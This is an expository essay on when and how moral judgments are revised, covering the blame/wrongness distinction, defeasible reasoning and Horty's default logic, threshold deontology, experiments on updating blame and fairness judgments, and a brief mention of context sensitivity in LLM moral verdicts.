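# How Moral Judgments Are Revised as Context and New Information Arrive

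## What counts as revising a moral judgment

A moral judgment is an assessment of an act or of the person who did it, such as that the act was wrong or that the person deserves blame. People often reconsider these judgments after learning more or hearing an objection, and sometimes reverse them. Philosophers ask when a change in judgment is justified, and psychologists ask what causes it. Researchers now ask both questions about AI systems as well.

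Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian at a crossing. Many observers who know only this will blame the driver. When they learn that the brakes failed, they stop blaming him. Then they learn that a mechanic had warned him about the brakes a week earlier and that he ignored the warning. They blame him again, but now for taking the car out at all rather than for anything he did at the crossing. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, similarly compared two truck drivers who each run over a child. The driver who is entirely without fault will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself with, while the driver who had failed to have his brakes checked will blame himself for the death.

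### Wrongness, permissibility, blame and character

It matters which judgment the observers were making. Psychologists have measured "moral judgment" by asking whether an act is bad, wrong, forbidden or blameworthy, but Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that these questions call for different judgments. Permissibility is about whether a norm allows an act, usually one that nobody has performed yet. Wrongness is about an intentional act already done, given the agent's reasons. Blame is directed at a person, and people can be blamed even for an accident if they could and should have prevented it. A judgment of character is an inference from the act to the sort of person who would do it.

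In the brake case, the collision is bad in all three versions. The brake failure removes the blame, because it left the driver unable to avoid the collision. The warning restores the blame, since the driver could have stayed at home. The warning also makes setting out look wrong and impermissible, and it suggests that the driver has a careless character, though one lapse is weak evidence for that.

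The evidence that blame and wrongness depend on different things is strongest for outcomes. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk and lose control on slick roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Cushman noted, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison, though it is hard to say that Peter behaved any worse. Cushman then wrote short stories that independently varied whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted harm, and whether harm occurred. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and she may or may not expect the heat to burn the partner's hand. Some participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, and others rated how much blame the agent deserved. Whether harm occurred explained 3% of the variation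 in wrongness ratings and 22% of the variation in blame ratings, while the agent's belief explained 62% of the variation in wrongness and 50% in blame. So an observer who assumed the pedestrian was only bruised, and then learns that the pedestrian died, may well blame the driver a good deal more but think the driving hardly more wrong than before.

Wrongness and permissibility are harder to distinguish. Some of the evidence comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began and Thomson (1985) developed in *The Trolley Problem*. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander is on a footbridge next to a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by shoving him into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person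 and saves five. Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man. On her account, both acts make a threat to five into a threat to one, but pushing does so by infringing a stringent right of the man's, while turning the trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

Everyone Thomson asked about Push agreed that it was impermissible, but larger samples are more divided. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked visitors to a website what the bystander should do. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Push. They point out that in Push, unlike in Switch, the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and killing him takes personal force. Their 70,000 participants were volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated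 men, so the percentages are less reliable than the ranking of Switch above Push, which held in every country.

Malle reports an experiment in which 65% of participants said that switching was permissible. In a comparable group, 49% called it wrong, whereas only about 35% should have done so if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, found a clearer difference between the two judgments in everyday cases, across four experiments with 1,438 people. In one story, an airline passenger refuses a request to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. On average, participants rated behaviour of this kind bad but permissible. Their judgments about the person's rights predicted how permissible they found it, and their judgments about the person's character predicted how wrong they found it.

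Other researchers have looked for this split and not found it. In several of the studies Malle reviews, participants gave nearly the same ratings for "wrong" as for "forbidden" or "impermissible". Malle suspects that the rating scales and the habit of asking about acts already done explain the similarity. Murray and colleagues suspect that the cause is the stories, which seldom contrast what people have a right to do with what it would be decent to do.

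A judgment of someone's character can also change while the judgment of their act stays the same. *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard's review of Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. An observer who learns of the motive only after hearing about the act should think less of the tyrant, but has no reason to stop judging the act permissible, since morality required it.

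A researcher who asks "how wrong was it?" before presenting a new fact and "how much blame?" afterward will mistake the difference between answers to two separate questions for a revised judgment.

### What comes before a change

A new fact is the simplest thing that can precede a change in a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives the example of a woman who steps on someone's toes. We are tempted to blame her, but the temptation disappears when we learn that somebody pushed her.

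A new argument can also give someone a reason to revise a moral judgment, even if it adds no facts. Foot had explained that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy man to save five patients who need organs because killing one is worse than letting five die. Thomson answered with Switch, in which a bystander can either do nothing and let five die or throw a switch and kill one. Anybody who accepts Foot's principle has to condemn throwing the switch. Someone who finds that hard to believe now has a reason to give up the principle and look for another defence of the verdict on the surgeon, even if they already knew every detail of both cases.

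Verdicts can also change when only the description does. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, 18% of participants who read Push in their native language chose to push the man, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. The two groups were different people, so no one revised a judgment, but the gap is large given that the story was the same. The line between a new description and a new fact is not always clear. Calling the mechanic's warning "urgent" may seem to only reword it, but it adds a fact for a listener who had taken the warning as routine.

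Social pressure might change a person's moral view or only keep them from voicing it, and only a change in the view counts as revising a judgment. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorse the sacrifice in trolley cases strike others as less trustworthy, and they found less endorsement in countries where people have few chances to replace their friends and partners. A correlation between countries is not enough to establish whether pressure changed people's views or only what they said. Disagreement can also be evidence. If five careful friends who know the same facts all consider the driver blameless, their agreement is some evidence that the sixth has missed something, though their annoyance with the sixth is not.

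### Revision, reversal and fluctuation

A revision is any change in a judge's moral judgment of the same act, whether in degree or in verdict. A reversal is a revision that changes the verdict to its opposite, such as from wrong to permissible.

Because a revision must concern the same act, a changed opinion of a person doesn't by itself count. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) observe that research on changing moral impressions typically presents a sequence of different behaviours, with good ones followed by bad ones or the reverse. A participant who thinks less of someone after a second, nastier act has revised an opinion of the person, but the judgment of the first act may be unchanged. The brake case is borderline because it depends on what counts as the act. The observer revised the judgment twice if the act is the whole drive, but only once if it is what the driver did at the crossing,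 since the news of the warning then led to a separate judgment about something else.

Observers can revise blame in small steps, but permissibility is closer to yes-or-no. In a billion-word collection of American English, Malle found that "bad" appears 216 times as often in graded phrases ("how bad", "worse") as in categorical ones, while the ratio for "permissible" and related words is between 0.2 and 1.5. The same minor fact may therefore change blame slightly and reverse a judgment of permissibility.

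Some changes in a person's answers are random fluctuation. A person who finds Push a close call may say yes on Monday and no on Friday without having learned or reconsidered anything in between. A judge who shows little of this fluctuation has high stability. Researchers can't tell from a single pair of answers whether a person revised a judgment or merely wavered, so they also have to ask the identical question twice and see what share of answers change anyway. Only changes beyond that share are evidence that the new fact or argument had an effect.

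### When a judgment should change

A moral judgment should change when, and only when, something relevant changes. A change is relevant if it bears on the right verdict, such as a new fact about intention or harm. A good argument also counts, since it can show that facts the judge already had are relevant. A judge can fail to meet this standard by being too rigid or too changeable.

| | The judgment changes | The judgment stays as it was |
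|---|---|---|
| Something relevant has changed | Warranted revision: the observer blames the driver less on learning that the brakes failed | Rigidity: the observer learns this and blames the driver as much as before |
| Nothing relevant has changed | Inconstancy: the observer blames the driver less on hearing the same story in another language | Constancy: the observer hears the retelling and blames the driver as much as before |

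The table leaves out the direction and size of a revision. An observer who hears about the brakes and blames the driver more is right to revise the judgment but does so in the wrong direction. A warranted revision must also be in proportion to its reason. When two relevant facts cancel out, a judge who ends up with the old verdict has not been rigid. A judge can easily avoid unwarranted changes by never revising, or avoid rigidity by giving way to everything, so a test for only one of these errors is weak evidence of how well someone judges.

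The hard part of applying the standard is deciding what is "relevant". Suppose an observer blames the driver less after learning that he is her brother. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people judged the same misdeed less harshly when a relative or friend committed it than when a stranger did. People also endorse such leniency, and think it right for others to go easier on their own kin. But they find it unacceptable for a professor to favour a student who is a relative over one who is not. The evidence comes largely from Western countries, where impartiality is highly valued, and it is not settled which judgment the family tie affects. In one study that Malle describes, participants considered a theft of $1,000 worth of clothes by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's closeness to them affected how bad they thought the theft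 was, but not how wrong they rated it.

Someone who thinks that loyalty changes what people owe each other will say the sister's revision was warranted, while someone who thinks a judge should ignore such ties will say she has been inconstant. Survey data on how many people side with her will not settle which of them is right.

Nagel's essay contains a partial test. In defending verdicts that depend on how things turn out, he pointed out that people can often state the dependence beforehand. Someone who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath knows, on the way upstairs, that the act will have been awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not. A change that follows such a conditional judgment is at least not a whim. But the sister could sincerely say in advance that she would go easier on her brother than on a stranger. The test identifies changes that judges would not acknowledge,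 but it cannot show that the changes they do acknowledge rest on anything relevant. Researchers can get better evidence of inconstancy from changes that hardly anyone would defend, such as those caused by the order in which the facts arrive.

### Path dependence

A moral judgment is path-dependent when it depends on where the judge started or the order in which information arrived, as well as on the information itself. For example, Ana might hear first that a driver's brakes failed and then that the driver had ignored a warning, while Ben hears about the warning first. Halfway through, they disagree, as sensible judges should, because Ana knows only of an excuse and Ben only of negligence. By the end, they have the same information. Ana's judgment is path-dependent if she still blames the driver less than Ben does because she had already excused the driver, but not if they now blame the driver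 equally.

Let J(s; a, b) be the final judgment of someone who starts from s and learns a and then b. The order makes no difference if J(s; a, b) = J(s; b, a). The starting point makes no difference if J(s; a, b) = J(t; a, b) for any two starting points s and t. A person can meet one condition and fail the other.

The order in which facts emerge can itself be informative. If the driver admits to the warning only after the police have found the mechanic's letter, the delay is evidence about the driver's honesty, and Ana may fairly consider it. Experimenters who study order effects therefore have to choose orders that carry no information for the participants. Dependence on the starting point is a particular worry for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other, because people start with different judgments.

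All of these distinctions apply to machines that give moral verdicts, such as large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and which write by repeating such predictions. Changing the description of a case can change a model's verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers added context to moral scenarios, and nearly all the models they tested became more likely to choose the option that breaks a rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequentialist additions had the largest average effect, followed by emotional and then relational ones. Whether such a shift is a warranted revision or inconstancy depends on whether the added details were relevant, and the relevance of relationships is disputed here as it is in the case of the driver's sister.

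## How one added fact can overturn a verdict

In the brake case, the verdict on the driver changed twice, although it remained true that the car hit the pedestrian and that the brakes failed. New facts can't overturn the conclusion of a deductive argument in this way. If all mammals are warm-blooded and whales are mammals, then whales are warm-blooded, and learning more about whales can't change that conclusion unless it shows that one of the premises is false. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic, meaning that if a set of facts Γ entails a conclusion A, then Γ together with any further fact B also entails A.

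Most moral reasoning is non-monotonic, or *defeasible*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a defeasible argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so new information can defeat it even if all its premises are true. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed this in contract law. Two people may meet the standard definition of a contract, and a judge may still find that there is no contract because of an exceptional circumstance, such as one of them having signed under threat. Pollock writes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that artificial intelligence researchers, unaware of the philosophers' work, rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s and studied its details much more closely than the philosophers had.

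### Outweighing a reason and cancelling it

A *defeater* is information that should make someone give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. Suppose a woman has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting* defeater because it is a reason to believe that her conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater because it is a reason to stop relying on Herbert. It isn't a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. But once she disregards Herbert's testimony, her original conclusion is reasonable again.

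Other considerations can outweigh a moral reason or cancel it. Nair and Horty (2014) give an example of each in *The Logic of Reasons*. In the first, you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. The reason to rescue Max outweighs the reason to meet Emma. The second example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, which would give the boy an excellent education but might undermine Colin's support for public education. Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in such decisions. The promise doesn't add a reason for the private school, but it excludes his worry about public education from the decision, however weighty that worry is. Raz calls this kind of reason *exclusionary*.

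The two kinds of defeat differ in whether the original reason still counts. If you miss lunch with Emma to save Max, you still had a reason to be there, and you owe Emma an explanation. If Emma had called off the lunch, you would have had no reason to go and nothing to explain. The brake failure is like the cancelled lunch, because it removes the driver's blame for the collision rather than outweighing it.

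A new fact can also change a verdict without adding or removing a reason, by making an existing reason weaker or stronger. Nair and Horty imagine Eric and Susan looking at an animal from a distance and disagreeing about whether it is a bird. Learning that Eric has poor eyesight may weaken his testimony enough for Susan's to prevail. Learning that Susan has unusually good eyesight would have the same result by strengthening hers.

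### Whether a reason always counts the same way

Most philosophers agree that a more important consideration can outweigh a promise, but they disagree about whether a promise always counts for something. In 1930 W. D. Ross proposed a list of *prima facie duties*, which include keeping promises, being just, showing gratitude and not harming people. In his view, each duty always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but none always settles whether the act is right. He did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties, which he thought principles govern, but a particularist about overall duty.

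In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends the *holism of reasons*, the view that the same feature can favour an act in one case, count for nothing in a second and count against the act in a third. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently. If someone has promised not to keep her next three promises, the fact that she has now promised to do something may be no reason to do it. Similarly, the fact that wiping a torturer's brow is considerate may not make the act any better.

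A follower of Ross could insist that consideration for the torturer counts a little and that the torture outweighs it. That leads to the same verdict as saying the consideration doesn't count at all, so we can't use the verdict to choose between the two descriptions. But if the consideration counted, there would be some reason to regret leaving the torturer to sweat, and few people will find any reason to regret it.

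Generalists can accept the examples and make the principle more complicated. The reason to act is then that one promised, the promised act is not immoral, and nobody extracted the promise by force. If someone finds another exception, the generalist adds another clause. Eventually the critics may run out of counterexamples, and the fuller principle will cover both cases where a promise counts and cases where it doesn't.

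Dancy replies that these clauses are not parts of the reason. A person who keeps an appointment does it because she promised. The fact that nobody was threatening her when she promised is not part of her reason but an *enabler*, a condition that allows the promise to be a reason. The generalist's clauses guarantee that the principle contains a reason somewhere, and Dancy asks why a reason should need a guarantee.

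The distinction seems right, but it doesn't refute generalism. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, argue that even if reasons, enablers and defeaters all vary with context, a finite set of principles could describe how they vary. They read Kant as holding such a view, on which the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that fit the cases are "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge point out that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure that involves no malice, then the principle that pleasure is good unless it involves malice would be true because of what goodness is, not by accident.

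A more practical difficulty is that nobody has the complete principle. We know there are exceptions we have not met and may not be able to imagine. Richard Holton allows for them by reading "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts at hand. Any new fact might make that clause false, so a judge can reach a verdict now and withdraw it later without having been wrong about the principle.

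Generalists and particularists often approve of the same revisions. Both can excuse someone for breaking a promise once they learn that she made it under threat. But when someone judges two similar cases differently, a generalist may require a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist may require only a reason.

### A promise, a drowning child and a lifeguard

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty works out how reasons support conclusions by writing them as *default rules*. A default rule X → Y means that X is a reason for Y, and δ1 < δ2 means that rule δ2 has priority over rule δ1. A special conclusion, Out(δ), means that the reasoner should leave rule δ out of consideration.

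Suppose that Dana has promised to meet a friend at noon. Three rules are enough for what happens next:

- δ1: Dana promised → keep the appointment
- δ2: a child is drowning nearby → miss the appointment, to save the child
- δ3: a lifeguard is already in the water → Out(δ2)

Saving a child matters more than being on time, so δ1 < δ2.

Horty then asks which set of rules Dana should reason with. He calls any such set a *scenario* and tests it as follows. Take the known facts together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario. A rule is *triggered* if its condition follows from these and nothing there excludes the rule. It is *conflicted* if the opposite of its conclusion already follows. It is *defeated* if a stronger triggered rule supports a contrary conclusion. A *binding* rule is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The scenario is stable if the rules in it are exactly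 the binding ones. (Horty adds a condition against circular arguments, such as A → A, which makes no difference here.)

**When only the promise is known**, the condition of δ1 holds and the conditions of δ2 and δ3 do not. In the scenario {δ1}, the promise rule is triggered and nothing opposes it, so the rule is binding and the scenario is stable. The empty scenario is not stable, because it leaves out a binding rule. Dana should therefore keep the appointment.

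**Dana sees a drowning child.** Both δ1 and δ2 are now triggered, and they support opposite conclusions. The scenario {δ1} is no longer stable, because the stronger rule δ2 defeats δ1. Under {δ1, δ2}, Dana would both keep and miss the appointment, so both rules are conflicted. In {δ2}, the rescue rule is triggered, nothing stronger opposes it, and there is no contrary conclusion. {δ2} is therefore the only stable scenario, and Dana should miss the appointment. The promise remains a reason, because δ1 is still triggered.

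Dana sees that a lifeguard is already in the water, so she should keep the appointment after all. The condition of δ3 now holds and nothing opposes its conclusion, Out(δ2), so δ3 is binding and excludes δ2. With δ2 excluded, nothing defeats the promise rule, δ1, which becomes binding again. The stable scenario is therefore {δ1, δ3}. Dana's earlier scenario, {δ2}, fails because it omits δ3. {δ2, δ3} fails because δ3 excludes δ2, and {δ3} fails because it omits δ1.

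The first verdict returns because the original reason for it still applies. The lifeguard's presence gives Dana no new reason to be on time. In the brake case, however, blame came back because the mechanic's warning gave a new reason for it. Now suppose that Dana's friend had also phoned to release her from the promise. That would add a rule whose conclusion is Out(δ1), removing the promise from consideration. With the lifeguard in the water, the need for a rescue would be out of consideration too, and Dana could go to lunch or not, as she liked.

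Another fact can reverse the verdict again. If the man in the water only looks like a lifeguard and can't swim, a fourth rule excludes δ3, the rescue rule comes back into force, and Dana should jump in. Horty gives an example with the same structure, in which one drug makes everything look red and a second drug is its antidote.

The example also bears on the dispute about holism. In the last version with a real lifeguard, the drowning child is no reason for Dana to miss her appointment, though a moment earlier it was a decisive one. The rules stayed the same throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning concludes that general rules can be indispensable even if Dancy is right that reasons vary.

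### What the logic leaves open

Dana herself has to rank a child's life above an appointment, because nothing in the logic does so. Horty lists several sources of priorities, including authority, reliability and the reasoner's own further arguments, and his system can treat claims about priority as conclusions that other rules support or defeat. But someone who sincerely ranked punctuality above rescue could enter that ranking and still get a stable scenario. The logic can show that a revision follows from a person's reasons, but not that those reasons are good.

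The order in which Dana learns the facts makes no difference, because the test depends only on the facts she has in the end. If she noticed the lifeguard first and the child second, she would still finish with {δ1, δ3}. But order can matter when reasons tie. Nair and Horty imagine someone who has accidentally promised a private dinner on the same evening to each of two identical twins. Neither promise is stronger, so there are two stable scenarios, one for each dinner. Horty considers three ways to respond. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every stable scenario, and so reaches no verdict about which twin to meet. A credulous reasoner accepts every obligation that holds in at least one stable scenario, and so ought to dine with each twin, though nobody could do both. Or the reasoner can pick a scenario arbitrarily, which is sensible for someone who has to choose. But if the reasoner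 picks the promise that came to mind first, the final judgment will be path-dependent.

Philosophers also disagree about what cancelling a reason amounts to. Dancy and Mark Schroeder treat it as the extreme case of weakening, in which a reason's weight falls to nothing. Horty once developed a similar theory, in which a rule is excluded when its priority falls below a certain level. He objects that on this view, anything that excludes a rule should also exclude every weaker rule. Suppose that a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should now obey the captain, although the captain's order was weaker than the major's. Dana's promise is like the captain's order. If the lifeguard's presence excluded everything weaker than the duty to rescue, it would exclude the promise too, and the first verdict would not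 return.

Horty grants that some cases go the other way. If a mathematician is too unreliable to trust, so is a less reliable colleague. For such cases, he adds the requirement that setting aside a rule also sets aside any weaker ones. A defender of the weakening view could answer that the colonel reduces only the major's order to nothing and leaves the captain's unchanged. That answer works for the soldier, but it means that a rule's original rank no longer determines which other rules are set aside with it, which is most of what Horty wanted to show.

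Pollock and Horty also disagree about whether a weak reason can cancel a strong one. Suppose Dana doesn't see the lifeguard, but an unreliable passer-by shouts that one is there. Pollock requires an undercutting defeater to be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, so Dana should still go to the child. Horty drops this requirement because the passer-by's report is about the lifeguard and what Dana sees is about the child, so the two don't conflict. He tentatively suggests that a reasoner who wants to prevent such cancelling can build protection into the stronger rule, which would be wise for Dana because a life is at risk.

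### When the stakes rise

A fact can also overturn a verdict by increasing something already at stake, such as the number of lives that could be saved. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome. The philosopher Christa Johnson describes two cases. In one, Leona could kill a healthy innocent person to save five dying patients. In the other, Janik could kill one innocent bystander to save millions. Many people think that Leona must not do it but find it hard to believe that Janik must not. *Threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, accepts both judgments by holding that the prohibition on killing applies until enough lives depend on breaking it.

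Suppose a poison has reached a town's water, and a doctor can make an antidote only by killing a healthy man for his blood. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing him is wrong if the antidote would save fewer than 1,000 people and permissible otherwise.

On this theory, killing the man for his blood is wrong when the doctor first hears that 400 people have drunk the water. It is still wrong when a second report raises the number to 999, although 599 more people will now die if the doctor refuses. Then one more patient arrives, and the killing becomes permissible. The doctor should therefore keep the same verdict after the large increase but reverse it after a single addition. An hour later, a truck brings enough ordinary antidote for 200 of the patients. Only 800 now need the man's blood, so killing him is wrong again.

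Critics think this is absurd. They ask how one more patient can make a forbidden killing permissible when the previous 599 made no difference, and why the threshold should be 1,000 rather than 900 or 1,100. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports that Larry Alexander regards thresholds themselves as ad hoc additions that deontologists make to escape devastating counterexamples, and that have nothing to do with the rest of their theory. If killing is prohibited because no one may use a person merely as a means, it is not obvious why that should stop mattering once enough people are at stake.

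One reply is that the threshold is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are bald and others are not. Similarly, killing one person might be clearly wrong to save 5 and clearly permissible to save a million, with no definite answer for a wide range in between. Adding the 1,000th patient then doesn't turn a clearly wrong act into a clearly permissible one. But the unclear range seems to need edges too, and a critic can ask why it begins at 300 rather than 301. Defenders can say that the edges are also vague, but this doesn't help the doctor with 700 patients decide what to do.

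A parallel debate concerns how much of some capacity a being needs to have moral status, that is, to matter morally for its own sake. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague, and defends the view that crossing one changes a being's status moderately rather than radically. Threshold deontologists could borrow this idea. Killing one to save 5 would be a terrible wrong, killing one to save 900 a much lesser wrong, and killing one to save 1,000 only just permissible. There would still be an exact line, but crossing it would make little moral difference. This also fits how the doctor might feel about the second report, which leaves the verdict unchanged but makes the case for refusing much weaker.

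Others would find the threshold by asking people for their common-sense intuitions. But people's answers to such questions can change for poor reasons, as when using a foreign language made them more willing to push the man off the footbridge. A threshold that dropped when the survey was in a second language would be nearly as arbitrary as a made-up one.

The objection applies to anyone who thinks that killing one person is wrong to save five but permissible to save a million, because the verdict must change somewhere in between, either at an exact number or across a vague range. Only two groups avoid it: absolutists, who say that Janik must let the millions die, and those who simply count lives, who say that Leona may kill her patient. Most people find at least one of these verdicts harder to believe than a threshold with no exact location. So the worry about where the threshold lies is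 a weak reason to give up threshold deontology, though Alexander's worry about why there should be a threshold at all remains.

A person who gives the same answer whether 5, 50 or 500 lives are at stake might be applying a threshold rather than ignoring the numbers. To find out which, a researcher has to keep raising the number of lives.

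## How people revise judgments when they learn more

Horty's rules show when Dana should change her mind about lunch, but people don't always change their minds when they should. An observer who has already blamed the driver might hear that the brakes failed and go on blaming him, or decide that he must have known they were faulty. Psychologists disagree about how common this is. They test it by asking people to judge an act, telling them something new, and asking them to judge it again.

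### Two accounts of blame

According to the *motivated-blame* account, people condemn first and then interpret the evidence to fit that judgment. A harmful outcome upsets them, so they see whoever caused it as more reckless or deliberate than they otherwise would. In 1992 the psychologist Mark Alicke had people read about a speeding driver who caused an accident. In one version the driver was hurrying to hide cocaine, and in the other to hide an anniversary gift. Kupfer and colleagues report that people attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver with the cocaine, although the act and the outcome were the same.

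That looks like bias, but a bad motive can also be evidence about how someone drove, since a person with cocaine to hide may well take more risks at the wheel than a person with a present to hide. The motivated-blame account also doesn't easily explain Cushman's finding that outcomes affect judgments of blame much more than judgments of wrongness. As Kupfer and colleagues point out, if anger about the outcome made people attribute a guiltier state of mind to the person who acted, they should also judge the act to be more wrong.

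Monroe and Malle (2019), in *People systematically update moral judgments of blame*, defend a rival account in which blame is *socially regulated*. Blaming someone is risky because the target may retaliate and other people think badly of an accuser who gets it wrong. Communities therefore expect an accuser to have *warrant*, meaning evidence that justifies the blame, and people who expect to have to justify their blame have a reason to follow the evidence. Praising someone by mistake carries very little risk, and research on praise fits this account. People blame someone much less for a bad outcome beyond the person's control, but they don't reduce their praise in the same way for a good outcome beyond the person's control.

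The two accounts differ on how people will respond to new facts. Suppose people rate the driver's blame from 0 to 100. One group hears about the collision and the brake failure together and gives him 20. A second group hears only about the collision, gives him 70, and then learns about the brakes. If blame follows the evidence, the second group should also end up near 20. If people get attached to their first judgment, the second group will lower its rating too little, perhaps only to 40, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Someone who started at 90 would then finish above someone who started at 60, even though both now know the same facts.

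Motivated blame also implies that aggravating facts should raise blame more than equally strong mitigating facts lower it. A person who wants to blame the driver will readily believe that a mechanic warned him, but will look for reasons to doubt that the brakes failed. If accusers have to justify themselves, the two kinds of fact should have about the same effect, because others can easily tell when they ignore a good excuse and point it out.

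The asymmetry is hard to test because researchers have to decide which facts are equally strong. The rating scale can also skew the results. If someone starts at 85 out of 100, an excuse can lower the rating by up to 85 points, but an aggravating fact can raise it by only 15. And if people who hear about a collision already assume the driver was careless, telling them so shouldn't change their ratings much.

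### Grading blame by the evidence

In six experiments by Monroe and Malle, participants read about someone violating a norm and rated how much blame the person deserved. Then they learned more about how it had happened and rated the blame again. They might learn that the person had acted on purpose, for a good or bad reason, or had acted by accident and either could or could not have prevented it.

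In the first four experiments, students, internet users and members of the wider community all changed their ratings more when the new information was stronger. They did not anchor on their first ratings, and mitigating facts changed their ratings about as much as aggravating ones did. Both results count against motivated blame, at least as a description of what people ordinarily do.

In the fifth experiment, participants made their judgments under *cognitive load*, meaning a second task took up some of their attention. The distraction didn't make them worse at taking excuses into account, and their revisions were still graded and symmetric. It should have made them worse if people condemned automatically and had to work at being fair.

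Kupfer and colleagues, by contrast, describe experiments in which people under cognitive load could still tell accidents from deliberate harm but judged the accidents more harshly than undistracted people did. A difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. In Monroe and Malle's procedure, the excuse arrives by itself after the first judgment and is hard to overlook. In an ordinary story, it is mixed in with the harm, and the reader has to weigh the two together. This explanation would fit evidence that young children and autistic people, who often judge by outcomes, rely more on intentions when a story makes them obvious. But nobody seems to have tested it directly, so the safest conclusion for now is that load doesn't always make people harsher.

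The sixth experiment showed the bias that was absent from the first five. Strong political partisans in the United States judged wrongdoers from their own side and the other side. When they learned that the violation was an accident or that the person had a good reason, such as self-defence, they reduced their blame less for wrongdoers from the other side. Monroe and Malle attribute this to people feeling less need to justify blaming an outsider.

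This is a plausible reading, but the result doesn't favour their account over its rival. A defender of motivated blame would also expect partisans to be unfair to their opponents, since they have a motive to be. To separate the accounts, researchers would need to test whether the bias shrinks when partisans have to defend their judgments to someone who will hold them to the evidence. A 2024 study by Staples and Plaks, which Kupfer and colleagues also review, provides further evidence that people distort the facts about outsiders. Participants read identical information about wrongdoers from their own group and from another political or racial group. They thought the outsiders had acted more intentionally, and blamed them more.

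### Judging a gift of three dollars

Blame might be a special case. Several habits of mind make any judgment harder to change, including anchoring, preferring options one has already chosen, and paying less attention to information that conflicts with a first impression. Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2020), in *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated*, asked whether these habits stop people from revising judgments about sharing.

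The 313 participants, all students at the University of Melbourne, judged people who had received $10 and decided how much of it to give to a partner. They first saw only the amount given and rated the decision on a continuous scale from morally bad to morally good. Then they learned how much the partner had given somebody else in an earlier round, which the giver already knew when deciding, and rated the decision again. A gift of $3 looks mean at first, but it looks better if the partner had given only $1 and worse if the partner had given $8.

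On average, the second rating differed from the first by about 17% of the length of the scale. In 22% of trials, it crossed the middle, from good to bad or the reverse. In earlier studies that asked people to reconsider without telling them anything new, only 1.2% to 4.8% of judgments reversed. The comparison is rough because those studies offered two options rather than a scale. On a scale, a small movement near the middle counts as a reversal, and the students had, on average, rated even or nearly even splits close to the middle. Still, an average shift of about 17% of the scale is too large to come from a few borderline cases.

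The revisions also followed recognisable principles. Before they knew the context, most students approved of gifts above $6 and disapproved of gifts below $4. Afterward, most approved when the giver had been more generous than the partner. About a third preferred givers who matched what the partner had done, and 18% disapproved of giving more than the partner had, perhaps because they thought stingy people don't deserve generosity. Students who had most strongly favoured equal splits at first tended to favour matching most strongly later (a correlation of 0.47). So people who revised their judgments in different directions after learning the same information were often applying different views of fairness, and the experiment can't show which of them were right.

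Some students seem to have withheld harsh judgment at first. They rated small gifts leniently, then lowered their ratings sharply if the partner turned out to have been more generous than the giver. Andrejević and colleagues suggest that people want more evidence before calling someone's action bad, since condemning others can have bad social consequences. Their evidence is a strong correlation (−0.61) between the first rating and the revision, but part of it comes from how the revision is calculated. The revision is the second rating minus the first, so anyone whose first rating happens to be high will tend to show a larger drop.

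The students knew on every trial that more information was coming, which may have made them cautious at first and readier to change their ratings later. People in ordinary life often don't know there is more to learn. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they did not preregister the study (publicly commit to their methods beforehand).

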